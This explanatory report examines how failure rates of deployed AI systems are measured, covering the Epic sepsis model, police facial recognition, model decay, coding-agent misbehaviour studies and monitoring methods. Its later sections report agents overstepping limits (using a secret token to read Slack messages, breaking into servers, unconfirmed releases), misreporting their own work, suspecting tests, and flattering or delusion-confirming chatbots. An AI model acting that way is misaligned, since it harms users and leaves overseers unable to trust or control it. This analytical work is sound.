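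Individual reports are also hard to interpret. Only two mention a death, both among users of the glucose monitor, and the people who reported those deaths didn't blame the device. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 73% don't show whether a health professional made the report. The FDA's form is designed to record whether a device malfunctioned, which works for a broken sensor. But a model that performs worse on one hospital's patients than on another's hasn't malfunctioned in that sense, and the doctor using it may have no way to notice.

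Recalls confirm that the reports are incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found nothing about 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled.

Even a full count of wrong outputs would not give a rate of harm, because a doctor may catch an error or make it worse. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a randomised experiment in which a systematically biased model lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the model's advice did not significantly reduce this loss. For routine care, Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no estimate of AI-related harm based on a count of how often the AI was used.

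### The Epic sepsis model

Measuring how often a medical model is wrong requires comparing its outputs with what happened to the patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this in 2021 for a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model updates every patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes how the Michigan team checked the scores against 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.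 A score of 6 or higher counted as an alert.

Healthcare Innovation reports that 2,552 patients developed sepsis, and that the model missed 1,709 of them and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | about 6,080 | about 29,820 | 35,903 |
| Total | about 6,920 | about 31,530 | 38,455 |

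The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false, so doctors would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation reports 15 patients, which doesn't fit the other figures.) If doctors re-examined patients at every alert to look for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

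Overall, the model was wrong in 20% of stays. Because sepsis is rare, a model that never raised an alert would have been wrong in only 6.6% of stays, but it would have been useless. A single error rate is therefore a poor summary of any model that looks for something uncommon.

The alerts matter most for patients whose doctors haven't already acted. Of the patients the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Of those it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients whose treatment was late, and it issued about 38 alerts in total for each one it flagged.

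Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Epic and the University of Michigan team tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that his team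 and the company disagreed about the definition. But the Michigan definition is more useful for a hospital that wants a warning.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but a low threshold should also reduce missed cases, and the model still missed two-thirds of them. With a higher threshold, it would have missed more. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are the most important outcome, but they also depend on the rest of the hospital's sepsis care.

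External tests of the same model gave AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

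| Health system | Sepsis among scored patients | AUC | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases without a usable score | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The fifth column counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the results of a standard blood test were in. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation, so the researchers excluded those patients. When they are included, as they must be in a hospital, the model flags about half of all cases in advance.

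The new model still beat the old one at every site. At the same 60% setting, 7% to 14% of the old model's alerts were correct, so the new one produced roughly half as many false alarms for each case it found. Some of its measured accuracy may be circular, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

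The model had its best AUC at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were right at Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. This was true even though the model raised false alarms for 12% of Oregon's patients without sepsis, compared with 4% of MetroHealth's. With the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, a model will give doctors a larger share of false alerts in a hospital where fewer patients have the disease.

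By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one, over four years after the Michigan results.

### Faces in a crowd

The choice of denominator matters even more in live facial recognition, because wanted people are much rarer in a street crowd than sepsis is in a hospital. Police set up cameras in a busy place, and software compares each passing face with photographs on a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to a photograph, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

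The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025. There were ten false alerts over the same period. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's own false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, so an innocent passer-by has roughly a one in 300,000 chance of triggering an alert.

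An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. If every arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and up to 1% of them were false. The true share is probably lower, because officers can confirm a match without making an arrest. This upper limit is about 3,000 times the rate per face, although both are based on the same ten false alerts.

The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, tried facial recognition cameras at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the cameras.

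| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | at least 962, if each arrest followed one | 10 | 0.0003% | at most 1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The two forces had the same false alert rate per face scanned, but almost all of the Met's alerts were correct and none of the other force's had been. The number of false alerts grows with the number of people scanned, while the number of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past. At the Met's rate, scanning 330,000 faces should produce about one false alert, and the other force's trial had produced one. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial ended with more than 500,000 faces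 scanned, still only one false match, and no arrests directly from the technology. The trial cost £320,000.

These figures don't show whether the software missed anyone. Perhaps no one on the watchlist used those stations, or some did and the cameras failed to recognise them. A missed match leaves no record, so measuring the miss rate would require putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. A low false alert rate means little without a miss rate, because the police could reduce false alerts to zero by demanding a perfect match.

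Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance isn't statistically significant. But the usual 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation if black people made up less than 44% of those scanned. Their share of London's population is far below 44%, though the cameras don't scan a random sample of Londoners. The Met's claim therefore depends on who walked past the cameras or on some other comparison, such as the make-up of the watchlist.

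The figures for all of 2025 are similar. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts, and SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces. If we make the same assumption about arrests, at most 1.2% of alerts were false.

### Does accuracy decay with age?

A model's failure rate can rise after release even if nobody changes the model. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested how common this is, using four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, two methods based on decision trees, and a neural network) and 32 datasets. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at American airports, 11 covered share prices, and the other six covered waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

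The researchers simulated each release. They picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some number of days later. After 20,000 such runs, they plotted the model's age against

**relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error just after training**

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. On their scale, a model scores 1 if it is as accurate as when it was new and 2 if its squared error has doubled.

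The underlying cause has to be distribution shift, because a model with frozen weights always handles a given input the same way, so its failure rate can change only if its surroundings do. In the formula for the probability of failure on demand, either P(x) changes, because the model receives a different mix of inputs, or F(x) changes, because the right answer for the same input has changed. Babic and colleagues call the first covariate shift and the second concept drift. A sepsis model would face covariate shift if its hospital opened a cancer ward and began admitting sicker patients. It would face concept drift if doctors started treating infections earlier, so that the same blood results led to sepsis less often.

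Vela and colleagues partly disagree, calling ageing a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain, partly because two models can age very differently on the same data. In one case, a neural network stayed accurate for a year before its errors grew very rapidly, while a linear regression on the same data barely changed. This shows that a given shift affects some models much more than others, but not that a model can get worse without any shift. A shift that is hard to see on a chart of the data can still greatly affect a particular model.

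Their method doesn't support using the 91% as a general rate of decay. They never state how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded, so the 91% could include models that got only slightly worse. For two of the datasets, they plot how often a model's error stayed below twice its starting value, but they don't give the share of all 128 pairs that failed this test.

The comparison also lacks a control, because Vela and colleagues compared each old model with its own performance when new, not with a newly trained model's performance on the same later data. If flight delays became harder to predict over the years, a new model would also have performed worse, and the old model's age would not explain the decline.

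Share prices, which account for 44 of the 128 pairs, add a further problem because squared error grows with the size of the numbers. If a share doubles in price and the model is still off by 2% on average, its squared error will be four times as large, and the model will look badly degraded although its percentage accuracy is the same. Models built from decision trees also predict poorly beyond the range of values they trained on, so their errors will grow if a price keeps rising.

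The sample isn't representative of models in use either. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and these aren't independent, since a storm can delay flights at several airports and a market crash affects most shares. Some of the choices could also have made decay look too rare. For instance, the researchers left out any dataset with an abrupt change, which deployed models can face. The study is good evidence that a model can decay even when its data look steady, but we can't use it to estimate what share of deployed models do.

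Some medical models have performed worse after release. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives rose over time while the share of its alerts that were correct fell. They also cite a long-running study of a model that predicts kidney injury. The study found that the amount of drift varied and that updating the model could improve its performance.

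Developers have released at least one new software version for 44.9% of the radiology AI devices that the FDA has authorised, according to another study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite. An update may reverse the decline in performance, but the FDA's records often don't show which version was running when an incident occurred, so it is difficult to tell whether the failure rate has fallen.

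## How often do language models and coding agents misbehave in everyday use?

Companies that run language models can log and count every request, but deciding which ones went wrong is harder. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so most researchers use another language model to grade them. Researchers also define misbehaviour in different ways, and their published rates range from about one in 5,600 to nearly one in three.

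### Meta's coding agent

Thousands of developers at Meta use a coding agent inside their code editor. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it treats the job as done. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 42,807 trajectories from five consecutive weeks and found at least one misbehaviour in 12,499 of them (29.2%).

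Researchers at Meta read hundreds of trajectories that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into types. They then set up a language model to look for each type in the wider sample.

| Misbehaviour | What counts | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | ignoring a constraint, omitting key details, explaining or editing too much | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Tool call failure | repeatedly calling a tool wrongly, or ignoring its error messages | 6,001 | 14.02% |
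| Unrequested changes | editing something the user didn't ask to change | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Loop | repeating similar steps with little progress | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | | 12,499 | 29.2% |

An agent can count as having misbehaved if it makes the same call three times in a row or explains its work at too much length, even if it completes the job, so this figure is not the share of jobs that the agent failed to finish. But an agent that follows every instruction and writes code with a subtle bug would pass all four checks.

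The grader was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of its flags to be correct. If 20% of the flagged trajectories were false alarms, the rate would fall to about 23%, not counting any misbehaviour the grader missed.

In the same study, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% and 18.7% of trajectories, and made unrequested changes in 5.2% and 6.6%, respectively. But Opus 4.5 got into loops more often (3.6% compared with 2.2%), and both models had tool call failures in about 11% of trajectories. Developers may have given the two models different jobs, so this isn't a clean test of which is more reliable.

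Nanda and colleagues built a system, also called Wink, that checks Meta's agent every few steps and sends it advice when something seems wrong. In one test, they ran the checks on 711 trajectories without sending advice, and 18.6% of the 3,864 checks found misbehaviour. In a separate trial, 5.3% of tool calls failed when Wink was off. The agent's failure rate is therefore 29% if one counts trajectories, 19% if one counts checks and 5% if one counts tool calls.

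Many of these failures seem to be temporary. A grader judged that agents recovered 91% of the time when Wink stepped in once, but in a randomised trial, developers with Wink had to intervene only 4.2% less often per session than developers without it. One likely reason for the small difference is that agents often recover without help, as the researchers saw in some cases when Wink's advice arrived late.

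### Failures that developers objected to

Another way to find failures is to look for users' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, with agents including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. It counts an episode of "misalignment" when an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or evidently wanted, and the developer objected in the chat.

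OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass by the same model threw out 46% of them, including some where the model had disapproved of the agent's behaviour but the developer hadn't complained. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

There were 78 episodes per 100 sessions, but some sessions had several. The chance of an episode was 52% if the previous session in the same repository had at least one, and 34% if it had none. These two rates imply that about 41% of sessions had an episode, provided the share stayed fairly steady from one session to the next. Because failures cluster, treating sessions as independent trials would make any estimate look too precise.

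The last column of this table is calculated from the researchers' figures. One episode can take several forms, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 30 |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | 21 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 18 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 14 |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | 9 |
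| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 8 |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | 2 |

In one case where an agent broke a constraint, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent carried out a full database migration instead. In a typical false report, the agent said that its tests or uploads had succeeded, but the next message showed that they hadn't.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and reduced trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work.

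With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 3,700. The severity labels add more uncertainty, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' final label in only 64% of the episodes the experts checked. The two experts initially agreed with each other on 71% of those episodes.

### Failures that nobody mentioned

This method misses every failure that the developer didn't mention. A developer who quietly fixes a bad line of code, gives up and closes the window, or never notices the problem leaves no objection in the log. For example, if an agent claims that all its tests passed when it ran only half of them, and the developer believes it without checking, the session looks like a success. The study must therefore undercount false reports, and it is most likely to miss the convincing ones.

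Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the logs miss some problems more often than others. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they often correct small bugs themselves without complaining. The logs also omit damage that appears weeks after a session ends.

Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% were resolved after the developer pushed back, and agents corrected themselves in only 3%. But the study's definition excludes mistakes that an agent repairs before the developer objects, so the 3% is not an estimate of how often agents catch their own mistakes.

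The measured rate also depends on what counts as an objection. Baumann and colleagues, who collected more than a quarter of these sessions for an earlier study, found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. All of their sessions involved command-line agents, for which Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per 100 user messages. Some of the difference is probably because Tang and colleagues kept only well-supported breakdowns and counted each one once, however many times the developer complained about it.

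### Different agents and changes over time

Agents inside a code editor had more than twice as many episodes of misbehavior per message as command-line agents, 13.2 per 100 compared with 5.1. Broken constraints made up 32% of episodes in editors and 49% on the command line. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 4.3 broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. But command-line sessions are longer, and the published shares imply that command-line agents broke more constraints per session, about 34 per 100 compared with 28 in editors.

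Among episodes that caused damage, 8% of those on the command line affected something outside the project, compared with under 2% of those in editors. Developers often give command-line agents bigger jobs, such as putting a website online, so these agents have more opportunities to affect the outside world.

The number of episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The researchers' trend line drops by about ten episodes per 100 messages over a year. Some of this drop may come from a shift towards command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message and are concentrated towards the end of the period. Moving entirely from editors to the command line would lower the rate by about eight per 100 messages, even if neither type of agent improved.

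Faulty code and wrong diagnoses also became a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and false reports became a larger share. The increase for broken constraints holds within each type of agent. The share of false reports also rose within each type, but neither increase was statistically significant. A failure can make up a growing share of episodes while becoming less common. If the overall rate halved while false reports grew from 20% to 25% of episodes, the rate of false reports would fall by more than a third.

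Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code because tests can check it automatically, while it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a developer's wishes or described its work honestly. This is plausible, but conversation logs can't confirm it. The sample also includes only sessions that people chose to publish, so it may not represent companies' private projects.

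### Mild and severe misbehaviour

A developer's own monitoring can catch failures that users don't report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Milder cases include exaggerating how well a job went.

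OpenAI estimated Astra's rates before release by simulating the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff.

| Model | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | 19.46% | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.62% | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 0 |

Astra's rate of mild misbehaviour is more than 200 times its rate of severe misbehaviour, as measured by the same monitor on the same tasks. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking the user for permission.

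These rates may not match what OpenAI's customers see, because its staff use the agent differently. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Even without the tasks where either model showed such suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

System cards also contain much higher rates from tests that developers made difficult on purpose. In one set of simulated office tasks, OpenAI gave Astra ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With its usual rules about when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Sol. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating failure rates in ordinary office work.

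### False claims in chat

Chatbots often fail by presenting something false as fact, which developers call hallucination. According to Aigazine, OpenAI measured hallucination in three models using thousands of prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the answers.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) | 1.1% | 7.3% |
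| GPT-5.1 Thinking (November 2025) | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate per response is six to seven times the rate per claim, because one response usually makes many claims. The per-response rate is more useful to someone who relies on a whole answer. At 5.8% per response, a person who asks ten unrelated questions has about a 45% chance of at least one answer with a major error. GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-5 on both measures.

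The Next Web (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not in the table because they probably come from a harder test, and including them would suggest that Sol was about twice as error-prone as the older GPT-5.2. The hallucination test in Astra's system card uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use. The drop is good evidence that Astra makes fewer mistakes than Sol on difficult questions, but it doesn't show how often Astra makes factual errors in everyday use.

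### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

A false claim that confirms a delusion does more harm than one that gets a film's release date wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, looked for the more harmful kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions at odds with their values. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

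A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for such harm. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes confirming delusional beliefs and fabricating information. Claude agreed too readily with users more often than it fabricated information. In some conversations, it used words like "CONFIRMED" when users described elaborate plots against them.

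Two other kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In the first, users left moral judgements to Claude, and in the second, they let it make personal decisions for them. For instance, some people asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and seemed to send them unchanged.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user had taken an action that conflicted with their values. Some users later wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The researchers checked both moderate and severe cases for harm, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

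Claude Opus 4.5 rated severity. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A grader that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of the human on every conversation the human hadn't rated severe. The agreement figure is therefore weak evidence that a rate as low as 0.076% is accurate. A smaller model had already screened the conversations and removed slightly more than 10% of those with moderate or severe signs.

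The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development. Software made up about 40% of conversations, which pulled the average down. A companion app built on the same model could have a much higher rate because more of its conversations would be about relationships.

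Even a low rate can affect many conversations on a popular service. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also seemed to become more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people who chose to leave feedback had changed.

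### Two failures across a whole service

Approval ratings contributed to one of the best-known chatbot failures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company gave the model corrective instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

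OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

OpenAI didn't publish the share of answers affected. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users then, and a change to the main model could reach most of them within days. Such an event would barely change a failure rate averaged over a year.

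Anthropic published some percentages for a different kind of failure, in which three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

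About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of people affected is much higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. Some people were affected repeatedly, since later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

Anthropic gave no such percentages for the other two bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other, caused by a fault in a compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips), could disrupt the model's choice of the next word.

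All three bugs were in the conventional software that runs the model, and the weights hadn't changed. Users of a learned system are exposed to faults in the code around it as well as to the model's own errors. Anthropic's tests missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

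### Why the published rates differ so much

The highest rate in this table is about 1,600 times the lowest.

| What counted as a failure | Model or agent | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four misbehaviours | Meta's coding agent | trajectory | 29.2% |
| Level 1 or 2 misbehaviour, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | final turn | 13.6% |
| Major factual error | GPT-5.2 Thinking | response | 5.8% |
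| False claim | GPT-5.2 Thinking | claim | 0.8% |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | conversation | 0.076% |
| Level 3 misbehaviour, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | final turn | 0.063% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | various coding agents | session | 0.05% |
| Action that conflicted with the user's values | mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | conversation | 0.018% |

Severity accounts for much of this range. Astra's rate is more than 200 times lower when only level 3 cases are counted. The public coding sessions contained almost 1,500 objections for every case of damage that was hard to reverse. A headline that 29% of agent tasks go wrong and a company's claim that serious misbehaviour is rarer than one in 1,000 could both be true of the same agent.

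The length of the task also matters. OpenAI flagged mild misbehaviour in 13.6% of single turns, while Meta's researchers searched whole trajectories. If each turn had an independent 13.6% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag would reach Meta's 29% after two to three turns. The gap between the two figures could therefore come entirely from the unit of measurement, although the companies define misbehaviour differently, so this doesn't show that their agents are equally reliable. On the same assumption, a level 3 failure rate of 0.063% per turn would mean that about 3% of fifty-turn tasks include such a severe failure.

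A broader definition also raises the rate. Meta's figure would be lower if explaining too much didn't count as failing to follow instructions, and higher if the researchers had also looked for bugs in the finished code. OpenAI went from tracking six categories of misbehaviour to eleven for the Astra card, so its totals could be higher than in earlier cards even if its models behaved the same. The comparison between Astra and Sol avoids this problem because OpenAI ran both models on the same tasks and judged them with the same monitor.

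## How are failures in use detected and counted?

A failure is counted only if somebody detects it. Operators of learned systems detect failures mainly through complaints, later outcomes that show whether an output was right, statistical alarms for changed inputs, and graders that read logged outputs.

### Complaints

Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But chatbot users, like developers who use coding agents, leave many failures unreported. The online shop whose chatbot fails in 1,950 of every 100,000 conversations will receive only 39 complaints about those failures if customers notice 40% of them and report 5% of those. A more prominent feedback button could double the number of complaints even if the chatbot failed no more often.

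Complaints can arrive within seconds of a failure or months later. For example, a customer may not discover that a chatbot was wrong about a warranty until the product breaks.

A failure can affect people who don't use the system. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Because the test was internal, OpenAI had no customers who could have complained about the agents.

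### Outcomes that arrive later

A biopsy can show that a model missed a tumour, and a crash can show that a self-driving car misjudged a gap. Outcomes like these are usually the best evidence of failure, because they don't depend on whether anyone suspected an error at the time.

Many outputs are never checked against what actually happened. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the bank won't find out that the applicant would have repaid. It sees only the model's mistakes about people who received loans. An output can also change the outcome, as when a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis. The alert then looks false, although it may have saved the patient.

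How long a failure takes to detect depends on the task. A crash is obvious at once, while a missed tumour may not be found for a year or more. If the developer updates the model every three months, evidence that takes a year to arrive will describe a version four updates old. Recent failure rates will also look too low, because some failures have not yet been found. Suppose a hospital knows of 12 tumours that its model missed in scans from six months ago, and past experience suggests that only 40% of misses are found within six months. A better estimate of the total missed is 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30.

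Even in software that makes thousands of decisions an hour, failures can go unnoticed for days or weeks. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that sometimes confused a client with a near-duplicate record. Each later step passed its checks because it was correct for the wrong client, and the operators took several days to notice odd patterns in the final decisions. A recommendation system began repeating itself, and the problem went undetected for one to two weeks. Another drifted towards sensational content, which went undetected for several weeks. Pandey doesn't name the systems or give failure counts, and he is proposing his own monitoring method, so these cases show that long delays happen but not how common they are.

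### Alarms for changed inputs

Operators who can't wait for outcomes can watch for signs of failure. The five software architects Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed described guarding models by monitoring inputs and setting rules for acceptable outputs. For example, software can cap the steering angle of an electric vehicle, whatever angle the model outputs. A watchdog program can also raise an alarm if a model suddenly takes much longer than usual to answer.

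Such alarms go off immediately, but only for signals that someone chose to monitor. In another of Pandey's cases, a service that supplied customer profiles kept timing out, and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. These values had the right format, so the logs showed no errors even though the system approved some requests it should have refused.

A drift alarm compares recent inputs with those from a reference period, such as the training data or a month when the system worked well. One common measure is the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit-scoring models. The operator sorts inputs into groups and calculates

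**PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p), summed over all groups**

Here p is a group's share of the inputs in the reference period, and q is its share now. The difference q − p and the logarithm are both positive if the group has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. Their product is therefore positive, so changes in different groups can't cancel out. By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

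The next table applies this to the shop's chatbot, which fails on 1% of simple requests and 20% of billing disputes. It splits the simple requests into two groups, password resets and questions about opening hours.

| | Opening hours | Password resets | Billing disputes | PSI | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference month | 50% | 45% | 5% | – | 1.95% |
| After a forced password change | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.43 | 1.95% |
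| After a confusing price rise | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.04 | 2.90% |

In the second row, the three groups contribute 0.275, 0.153 and 0 to the index. The total is well above 0.25, so the alarm goes off, but the failure rate hasn't changed because the chatbot handles both kinds of simple request equally well. In the third row, the index stays far below 0.1 while the failure rate rises by almost half. The index measures how much the mix has changed, not which inputs are difficult.

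A drift alarm also can't detect concept drift. If the shop changes its opening hours and nobody updates the chatbot, every answer about opening hours would be wrong and the failure rate would be about 51%, but the index could stay at zero.

Chance can also move the index. If the shop had only 100 conversations in each month, random variation alone would produce an average index of about 0.04, the same as after the price rise. More conversations would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't help the operator choose the right groups. Choosing them is particularly hard for language models because the usual drift tests, as Pandey notes, were designed for structured data, not free text. An operator can have another model sort conversations by topic, but then a change in how that model sorts them would look like a change in what customers want.

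A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check some outputs and shouldn't count as a failure itself.

### Graders that read the logs

A grader can read every logged output within minutes, without needing a complaint or a later outcome. But it works only from the log, so if an agent reports sending a payment and the log doesn't include the bank's reply, the grader may be unable to tell whether the report is true.

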